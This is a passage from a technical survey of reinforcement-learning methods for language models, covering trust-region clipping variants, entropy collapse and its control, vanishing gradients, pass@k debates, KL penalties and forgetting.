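| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.08 | 46.57 | 47.41 |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as GRPO and about twice as many as Clip-Higher, but it clipped a different mix of tokens. Under the fixed limits, upper-limit clipping of tokens with probabilities below 0.2 made up about a fifth of all clipping, and as much as 60% in GRPO's first 50 steps. BandPO reduced that share almost to zero. Average accuracy fell on all four models when BandPO's limits for likely tokens were loosened to match Clip-Higher's, so the stricter treatment of likely tokens seems to have helped too.

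BandPO's drawbacks are modest. Its KL limits have no simple formula, so they need a numerical solver or a lookup table. The divergence threshold also needs tuning for small models. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 20.4 with a threshold of either 0.03 or 0.10.

### Objections to a hard cutoff

DPPO's mask switches a token's gradient from full strength to zero as soon as the divergence crosses the threshold. In June 2026, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a group that included several of DPPO's creators, criticised this in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*. A small error in the estimated divergence can flip the decision, and a token that has moved too far gets no push back. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by a continuous weight:

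$$w_t=1-\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\hat A_t(\rho_t-1)\big)\,\frac{|\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\mu(a_t\mid s_t)|}{\delta}.$$

An update that moves a token's probability away from its old value gets less weight as the gap grows. The weight reaches zero at the threshold and then turns negative, which pulls the probability back. Updates that return the probability towards its old value get more weight.

DRPO matched or beat the best competing method in all six settings tested, including two with 8-bit arithmetic. The explanation for these results is less convincing. The reported threshold was 12.5, and no probability can change by more than 1, so by the formula every weight stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and no gradient ever reverses. Tuning also accounts for part of the lead. With 8-bit training and sampling, raising DPPO's threshold from 0.15 to 0.6 made it perform about as well as DRPO.

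A follow-up a month later, *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* by Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), questions DPPO's use of the sampled token's ratio to judge an update's direction, even though DPPO measures distance by divergence. Suppose training has raised the top token's probability from 0.60 to 0.80 and another token's from 0.05 to 0.06. If the second token has a positive advantage, the version of DPPO that tracks 20 tokens blocks its update, because its ratio is above 1 and the divergence is large. But raising that token's probability lowers mostly the top token's, which brings the policy closer to the old one. Zhou and colleagues instead calculate whether the next step would increase the divergence, and report better training with this rule.

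DPPO also applies the same threshold at every position, as *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The proof of the bound gives a reason to vary the threshold by position. A change at token $t$ can interact with all $T-t$ later tokens, so the same shift can do more damage near the start of a response than near the end.

### Which movement needs a limit

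Qi and colleagues looked for the updates that cause collapse by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve at least sometimes. A stable method should eventually solve all of them. DPPO came close, but CISPO and a policy gradient with uncapped ratios both collapsed, even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

The next experiment added the weakest mask that would keep the uncapped method stable. It blocked an update only if the response had a negative advantage and the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates was enough, though they made up no more than 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The dangerous updates were therefore large drops in the probability of tokens to which the sampling policy had assigned high probability. A fixed ratio limit is no stricter on these drops than on tiny drops in the probability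 of rare tokens.

The choice of reference probabilities also mattered. Many systems clip relative to old probabilities recomputed by the trainer, which hides the mismatch between the trainer and the sampler. When Qi and colleagues made DPPO use recomputed probabilities, it collapsed. Using the sampler's own probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which they estimate takes up about a quarter of training.

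In Yao and colleagues' experiments, performance did not decline without a limit in three of the six settings. It declined in the other three, including a drop in Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 0.25 to 0.17. These results and the stable Dr. GRPO run partly support the claim that clipping is unnecessary, but developers can't easily tell in advance which runs will be safe without a limit.

Limiting how far the policy moves from the sampling policy does not prevent every collapse either. When Zhang and colleagues made only one update per batch, every ratio was 1, so clipping had no effect. GRPO improved at first, then collapsed within 800 steps. Their alternative skips any response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86, because changing a probability close to 1 by a given amount causes a large KL divergence. This kept training stable without comparing the policy to an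 older one. Gradient noise may also have contributed to the collapse, as it seems to have in the on-policy runs with long responses.

The experiments still support the trust-region rationale for limiting how far updates move the policy from the one that sampled the data. They give much less support for keeping each sampled token's ratio within a fixed interval. DPPO and BandPO return to limiting divergence, as trust region policy optimization did before PPO.

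## Where does exploration come from when entropy starts low?

A randomly initialised Atari policy tries all 18 joystick actions about equally often, so its entropy starts near the maximum of ln 18, or 2.9 nats. PPO's entropy bonus only delays the policy's narrowing to a few actions. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few continuations before reinforcement learning begins, such as two ways to begin a proof, and it explores by sampling among them.

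### What an entropy bonus does over a vocabulary

Suppose only three of 32,000 tokens make sense in some state. The model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.14, and the other 31,997 tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. The entropy is 1.08 nats. Making the three sensible tokens equally likely would raise it to 1.25. Moving 9% of the total probability from the sensible tokens to the nonsense tokens instead would raise it to 2.20. The maximum is 10.37, for a uniform policy that picks a sensible token about once in 10,700 draws.

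A small entropy bonus at first spreads probability mostly among the sensible tokens. The gradient of the entropy with respect to a token's logit is $-p_i(\ln p_i + H)$, which is tiny when $p_i$ is tiny. If each token has its own logit, the first small step takes probability from the top token and gives about 98% of it to the other two sensible ones. Once those three are nearly even, the only way to gain more entropy is to move probability to the nonsense tokens in the tail.

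If training maximises expected reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy, the best policy for this one decision gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$. Say a sensible token leads to a reward of 1 and a nonsense token to 0. With $\tau = 0.1$, the nonsense tokens together get

$$\frac{31{,}997}{31{,}997 + 3e^{10}} \approx 33\%.$$

If a policy chose among 18 joystick actions and three were good, the 15 bad ones would together get 0.02% of the probability. An entropy coefficient that is harmless there can still ruin a language model, because it chooses among many thousands of tokens.

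Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the entropy bonus hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the other baselines. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, also saw no benefit from adding an entropy bonus to GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 47.0% on three mathematics benchmarks with the bonus and 47.2% without it.

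Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses one odd exception, an experiment in which an entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on the MATH500 benchmark by 27.4%. The bonus carries no information about which answers are right, so it must have brought out something the model could already do.

### Entropy collapse and the law fitted to it

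Without an entropy bonus, entropy usually falls quickly. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

They found that a simple formula fitted the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

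The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. If, for illustration, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy would be 24% at an entropy of 0.6 and 33% at 0.3. It could never exceed $b - a$, or 40%, because entropy cannot fall below zero. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. The algorithms GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all followed the same curve.

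The explanation for the fall is a covariance. Assuming a separate logit for every token in every state, Cui and colleagues show that one policy gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the entropy in state $s$ by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\ \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big).$$

For natural policy gradient, which measures steps by how much they change the distribution, the extra factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ disappears, leaving the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1. If the likely token gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is 0.20, and entropy falls. If the rewards are swapped, the covariance is −0.20 and entropy rises.

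A pretrained model's confident choices are usually good, so the first case is more common. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was largest for easy prompts. A few tokens contributed far more than the rest. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

Entropy can also rise on its own. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of agent training, generalizes the identity by replacing each response's advantage with the rate of change of its log-probability. If failed and successful responses have similar gradients, and those of the failed ones are large enough, an update lowers the probability of every sampled response, including the correct ones. When log-probability falls most for the most probable responses, the covariance is negative and entropy increases.

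### The tokens where the choice is real

An entropy bonus applies to every token, but only some tokens involve a real choice. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang et al.) varies Qwen3-8B's sampling temperature separately for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and for the rest. Raising the temperature worked far better on the high-entropy tokens than on the rest, where it could make the model write nonsense. Lowering it also hurt accuracy more on the high-entropy tokens.

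One view is that a uniform entropy bonus suits robot policies but disrupts the near-certain tokens that keep text fluent, while Clip-Higher raises entropy mainly where it is already high.

Their experiment with training on only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens points the same way. The gain grew with model size across three models, and the middle one, with 14 billion parameters, improved by 3.0 points. The largest, with 32 billion, went from 45.6% to 56.7% on AIME 2025. Training on the top 20% of tokens kept overall entropy higher than training on the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens, so better exploration may explain the gain. But responses also grew longer, from an average of 5,849 to 7,227 tokens for the largest model, which could have helped by itself.

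Reinforcement learning mostly left the model uncertain at the same positions as before. After 1,360 steps of ordinary DAPO training, 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth for entropy were also in the top fifth under the base model.

### Controlling the entropy curve

Cui and colleagues use two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, to target the few tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov drops the gradients of a random selection of them, about 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov penalises changes to the distribution at the positions with the highest covariance. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about two points. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did.

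PPO's ordinary clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adjusting the two clipping limits can be enough to prevent entropy collapse.

Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, lets the developer choose the whole entropy curve. Positive advantages tend to lower entropy and negative ones tend to raise it, as long as the sampled response is likely enough. GRPO's advantages average zero within a group, but entropy still falls because the model gives its successful responses higher probability than its failures. Entrocraft therefore discards the responses with positive advantages when entropy drops below the target range, and those with negative advantages when entropy is too high.

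A constant entropy target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 training problems. By then the model failed so rarely that the steps meant to raise entropy depended on very few responses. The best schedule lowered the target linearly, from between 0.6 and 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2. With Entrocraft, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 13.1% after 100,000 problems to 16.2% after 400,000, while GRPO's fell from 9.9% to 9.4%. Clip-Cov reached 15.0%, but its MATH-500 score fell from 79.7% to 77.5% over the last 100,000 problems as entropy exploded.

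These results do not directly contradict the fitted law, because Cui and colleagues proposed it for training without entropy control. They also doubted that it was universal, because other researchers had seen different entropy patterns with other models and data. But the results undermine the idea that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy.

The clearest test comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in many ways on the same kind of data. One run used an adaptive entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its value before training. The bonus's coefficient grew while entropy stayed too low. The table gives percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Training made four updates per batch unless marked otherwise.

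| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.40 | 68.35 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.12 | 74.39 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 44.99 | 71.26 |
| GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.35 | 73.75 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 44.96 | 75.83 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.54 | 70.95 |
| Only positive advantages | 0.015 | 42.30 | 67.65 |
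| Only negative advantages | 0.884 | 42.70 | 73.49 |

Accuracy more than doubled with the adaptive bonus, whereas it should have stayed near 20% if it depended on entropy alone. The first five training methods ended with entropies between 0.017 and 0.309, yet their accuracies were within 1.5 points of one another. The law therefore describes how uncontrolled training usually goes, and its ceiling is not a limit on what the model can learn.

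Higher entropy also coincided with worse coding performance in these models, which were trained only on mathematics. During training, the correlation between entropy and coding accuracy was −0.80. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GRPO scored 12.37% and the version with the adaptive bonus scored 6.31%.

The entropy term in the advantage comes from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025). It raises the advantage of uncertain tokens by at most a fixed fraction of the original advantage, so it can't change the sign. The term is meant to encourage exploratory reasoning, but it left entropy among the lowest in the table, probably because the gradient treats it as a constant. It therefore makes the uncertain token that was sampled more probable and does nothing to keep the alternatives likely.

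Accuracy can even improve when training deliberately lowers entropy. *Taming the Thinker* (Wei, Sun et al., 2026) lowers the advantage of the most uncertain tokens in correct responses and raises it in wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model trained this way lost more than half of its entropy but averaged 72.1% on 12 mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.6% for DAPO, with responses about a sixth shorter. DAPO kept entropy high without gaining from it. However, the training set had only 2,500 problems, and accuracy during training did not clearly rise with either method.

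*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes a similar experience. Entropy stayed high in one run while accuracy fluctuated, and some low-entropy runs were productive. The report advises reading entropy together with validation scores.

### When every response earns the same reward

A model can produce eight different responses to a problem and still learn nothing, if all eight are wrong. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, even if the policy is far from optimal. A simple bound shows why. Subtracting the average reward $V$ does not change the expected gradient, so

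$$\|\nabla V\| = \big\|\mathbb{E}[(R-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)]\big\| \le \sigma_R\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\|^2},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the reward over responses to the prompt.

Take a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The standard deviation is 0.032. In a group of eight, the chance of at least one success is

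$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

In the other 99.2% of groups, every advantage is zero. The model needs about 125 groups, or 1,000 responses, to get one group it can learn from, though the update from that group is large. For a problem that the model solves half the time, it can learn from 99.2% of groups.

If a single logit controlled success, the expected gradient would be $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. That is about 0.001 for a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts and 0.25 for one it solves half the time. The gradient is just as small for a problem solved 999 times in 1,000, but the model has almost nothing left to learn from that problem.

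Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, but they rescale the whole batch, so prompts with varied rewards still outweigh the hard one. The same paper shows that PPO's objective also has this problem. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, cannot help when all the rewards are identical. A learned reward model usually gives slightly different scores, and the division turns these small differences, which may only be noise in the reward model, into full-sized advantages.

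Sampling more responses helps only in proportion to the compute it uses. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing a success. DAPO discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong so they don't dilute the batch, but this provides no signal about the hard problem. Wei and colleagues keep these groups, because their entropy term gives some tokens a nonzero advantage even when every response fails. But that advantage reflects only where the model was uncertain, not which choice would have led to a correct answer.

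### Does reinforcement learning reach beyond the base model?

If learning depends on sampling a success first, reinforcement learning may only make a model better at finding solutions that it could already produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

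Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for a limit on what reinforcement learning adds to a base model in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with verifiable rewards did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. As a hypothetical example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and training turns it into a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem (pass@1), the trained model solves 60% and the base model solves 2% on average. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 60%, while the base model would solve 99.4% on average.

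NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) replied that training had usually been too short and too narrow. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. Cui and colleagues took a middle position, arguing that the ceiling comes from the loss of entropy rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

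The Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs in the table above support parts of both views. GRPO with one update per batch raised pass@64 in mathematics from 68.35% to 74.39%. On AIME 2025, the model solved 15 of the 30 problems within 64 attempts, up from 10. Compared with one update, four updates per batch gave slightly higher single-attempt accuracy but a lower pass@64 of 71.26%. Training on positive advantages alone reduced pass@64 below the base model's. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, GRPO with one update per batch raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@64 from 80.46% to 72.90%.

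Evidence from 2026 also shows that the outcome depends on the method. In the *Start Classifying* experiments, PPO with an ordinary critic lowered pass@256 below the base model's, while PPO with a critic that predicts a distribution over values raised it. Entrocraft reached an average pass@32 of 78.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 74.0% for GRPO. Li and colleagues don't include the base model's score in that comparison, so we can't tell from it whether training improved on the base model.

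Theory puts the limit in terms of coverage, meaning how much probability the base model gives to correct solutions. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy succeeds with probability

$$\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-q},$$

where $q$ is the base model's success rate. At $\beta = 0.1$, a success rate of 0.001 could rise to 96%, but one of $10^{-9}$ could rise only to about 0.002%. Removing the KL penalty removes this limit, but the model still has to find a solution to learn from. At a success rate of $10^{-9}$, a million samples have a 0.1% chance of including one.

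This argument treats each problem separately, but a real model shares its weights across problems. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, so it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model succeeds about 3% of the time before it has been rewarded on the hard problem. Training can then reinforce those successes. Long training on varied tasks could therefore reach solutions that were out of practical reach at the start. This would be consistent with both ProRL's results and those of Yue and colleagues.

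Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves within k attempts. It can't prove that a solution was absent from the base model, since a softmax gives every response some probability. A model with a success rate of 0.5% on a problem solves it within 64 attempts only 27% of the time, but almost always solves it within 1,024. Pass@k scores also depend on the sampling temperature and the limit on response length.

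Lucky guesses also become a problem at large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would get a given problem right within 64 attempts 6% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A base model's lead at very large $k$ may therefore come partly from correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Tasks that require a formal proof avoid this problem because the checker examines every step.

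## What must training preserve that a random policy did not have?

A robot controller that starts with random weights has no skills for training to preserve. A pretrained language model can already translate French, write code and hold a conversation. A reward for correct arithmetic measures none of these skills, so an update can damage the model's French without lowering its reward. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest InstructGPT model with PPO alone, it scored 24.2 BLEU on French-to-English translation, compared with 38.9 for GPT-3.

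### A moving anchor and a fixed one

Clipping doesn't prevent this kind of loss, because it limits change relative to the policy that sampled the latest batch, and that policy changes with every batch. If a token's probability rises by a fifth in each of 20 batches, it ends up 38 times as high without leaving the clipping range.

The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from a frozen reference policy. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. GRPO's original objective contains both clipping and a KL penalty, as *BFS-PO* (2026) sets out. Clipping has no effect on the first update of a batch, but the KL penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference if earlier batches have moved it away.

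The difference shrinks if developers keep replacing the reference. *SPOGW* (2025) describes a version of GRPO in which the reference can be the checkpoint from the previous round, which also generated the training data. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, much as a trust region does, but the policy can still drift far over many rounds.

### What the penalty makes optimal

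With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

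The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this formula to check how close their trained policies came to optimal.

Suppose a model gives one response with probability 1% and another with probability 99%, and the rare response earns 0.3 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the rare response by $e^{3}$, or about 20, which raises its probability to about 17%. With $\beta = 1$, the probability would rise only to 1.3%, and with $\beta = 0.05$, it would rise to 80%. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

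Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If the reference policy produces one wording of a correct answer four times as often as another, so does the optimal policy.

### Updating a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the reward's evidence for a response, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by an evidence factor of 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%.

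Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give the better response a probability of 100%, even if its reward were only 0.001 higher. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly, so it differs from reward hacking. A model trained this way to write stories would always write the same one. For translation or summarisation, a user may want only the best output, but a collapsed model's probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty.

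The argument is weaker for pass-or-fail rewards. All correct responses tie for the highest reward, so a policy that mixes them is as optimal as one that always gives the same correct response. Training may also stop far from the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after two million sampled continuations, though longer training mostly closed it.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why reward in RLHF grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, but the formula holds whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

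### Early evidence from language models

Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They used a KL penalty as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy from moving too far from text where the reward model was valid. In the story task, the penalty was also part of the goal, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

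Without the penalty, the model wrote gibberish, even with an entropy bonus in its place.

Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model, so Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen distance. For cheerful story continuations, they aimed for 10 nats over 24 tokens. At that distance, a typical continuation is about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model.

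InstructGPT also needed the penalty. Labellers' ratings were poor with $\beta = 0$ and with $\beta = 2$, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. But a well-chosen penalty did not preserve the model's other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective, which trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text:

$$J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log\pi(x)].$$

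Training used eight pretraining examples for each response sampled for PPO, which doubled the training time. The table gives scores for 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
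| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the performance lost on translation and SQuADv2, with little effect on labellers' preferences. It helped much less on DROP, where the supervised model did almost as badly as PPO.

A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times its usual value, the reward fell considerably and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. The penalty used the original GPT model as its reference, so the incomplete recovery cannot be explained by fine-tuning damage in the reference model.

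A likely explanation is that the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update can change how it translates French without changing the measured KL divergence much. Pretraining text provides a gradient for abilities that the training prompts neglect.

### The same problem in Minecraft

An experiment outside language helps show whether an anchor's value comes from text or from pretraining. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used about 70,000 hours of online video to train a model to imitate people playing the video game Minecraft, choosing key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. They then applied phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO, and rewarded the agent for collecting the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. Skilled players usually need more than 20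 minutes and 24,000 actions to make one, and the agent had ten minutes.

Collecting one log from a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent that attacked at random half the time would succeed once in $2^{60}$ tries. The agent earned almost no reward when reinforcement learning started from random weights with an ordinary entropy bonus. It reached a reward of about 13 when training started from the pretrained model. When the pretrained model was also trained to imitate early-game videos before reinforcement learning, the agent reached 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes.

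For the pretrained agents, Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the frozen pretrained policy. An entropy bonus is itself a KL penalty with a uniform reference, because for a policy over $|A|$ actions

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\log|A|-H(\pi).$$

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats entropy regularisation as a special case of KL regularisation. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action, an entropy bonus makes it act randomly, whereas VPT's KL penalty makes it act like a human player.

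Without the penalty, the best version of the agent stalled after 100,000 episodes and never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agent forgot how to make a pickaxe while learning to chop wood, before it had got far enough to be rewarded for making one. A penalty on forgetting can therefore help exploration as well as protect old skills.

The direction of VPT's penalty suits this purpose. It uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, while RLHF normally uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose the pretrained policy takes some action 1% of the time and training reduces this to one in a million. VPT's divergence is then 0.08, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The RLHF divergence is 0.01 and stays near that value even if the probability falls to zero, so it does little to protect a rare skill.

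The comparison is imperfect because the run without the penalty used a lower learning rate. At the usual rate, that agent did not even learn to collect logs, so Baker and colleagues used the best of five lower rates they tried. The penalty evidently also stabilised the updates. Each result comes from a single run. Still, the agent produced no text, so a useful prior is enough to make an anchor valuable. The researchers gradually reduced the penalty's weight so that the agent could eventually depart from human play where that earned more reward.

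### Training without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty since 2025. DAPO removed it, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long responses, followed. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the usual justification that divergence from the initial model is acceptable when training a model to reason. Dropping the penalty also avoids running the reference model on every response.

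With an automatic checker, the penalty no longer has to keep responses where a reward model is reliable, but the checker does not keep the text close to ordinary language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that a model trained with verifiable rewards can drift arbitrarily far from ordinary language while still maximising its expected reward. The theorem shows only that such drift is possible, and the paper acknowledges that practical runs may need very little drift. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a mild example.

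*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on models that reason about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks at most points in training, but its reasoning ability gradually declined as training continued. The model trained with the penalty did consistently better on general benchmarks.

Even in RLHF, an explicit KL penalty may add little to stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an experiment in which, at the same KL divergence, the penalty raised the score from the reward model being optimised but not the true reward.

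Dropping the penalty is safest when a reliable checker provides the reward, the run is short enough to limit drift, and the developer tests the model on more than the training task. A later training stage can repair some of the damage, as DeepSeek's did for readability and instruction following. Dropping the penalty is much harder to justify when a learned model provides the reward or when the finished model must keep abilities that nobody measures.

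### Why on-policy training forgets less

Reinforcement learning can preserve most of a pretrained model's other abilities even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, producing dozens of models with different settings. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models had lost a substantial part of theirs. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

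The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

The divergence is smaller because the policy learns from its own samples. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, in many different wordings. Keeping only the correct responses multiplies the probability of each by five, so the new policy is $\ln 5 = 1.6$ nats from the old one. A supervised dataset might instead contain one particular correct response, to which the model gave a probability of 0.001. A policy that always writes that response is also always correct, but it is $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats from the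 old one.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a related argument in a simplified model. Even if every demonstration is correct, supervised training also teaches the style of the demonstrations, and learning that style can disturb earlier knowledge. A correctness reward does not favour one style over another.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation with two further methods. A version of REINFORCE that trained only on the model's own correct responses caused as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on both good and bad responses written by other models, caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depended on where the responses came from, not on whether training used negative examples. Supervised training can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if its data are close enough to the original model, as it did in the image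 experiment with labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one, which is also the limit of the KL-penalised optimum as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. However, the proof assumes an idealised update that reweights responses exactly. Ordinary softmax updates raise the logits of already probable responses faster, so the policy increasingly favours some correct responses over others. Real training can therefore produce a policy that is less varied and further from the original model than the theorem implies.

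### What on-policy training still forgets

Tests in 2026 mostly confirm that reinforcement learning does little harm to unrelated skills. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-distilled models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning. *FIPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning leaves the next-token distribution unchanged at more than 98% of positions.

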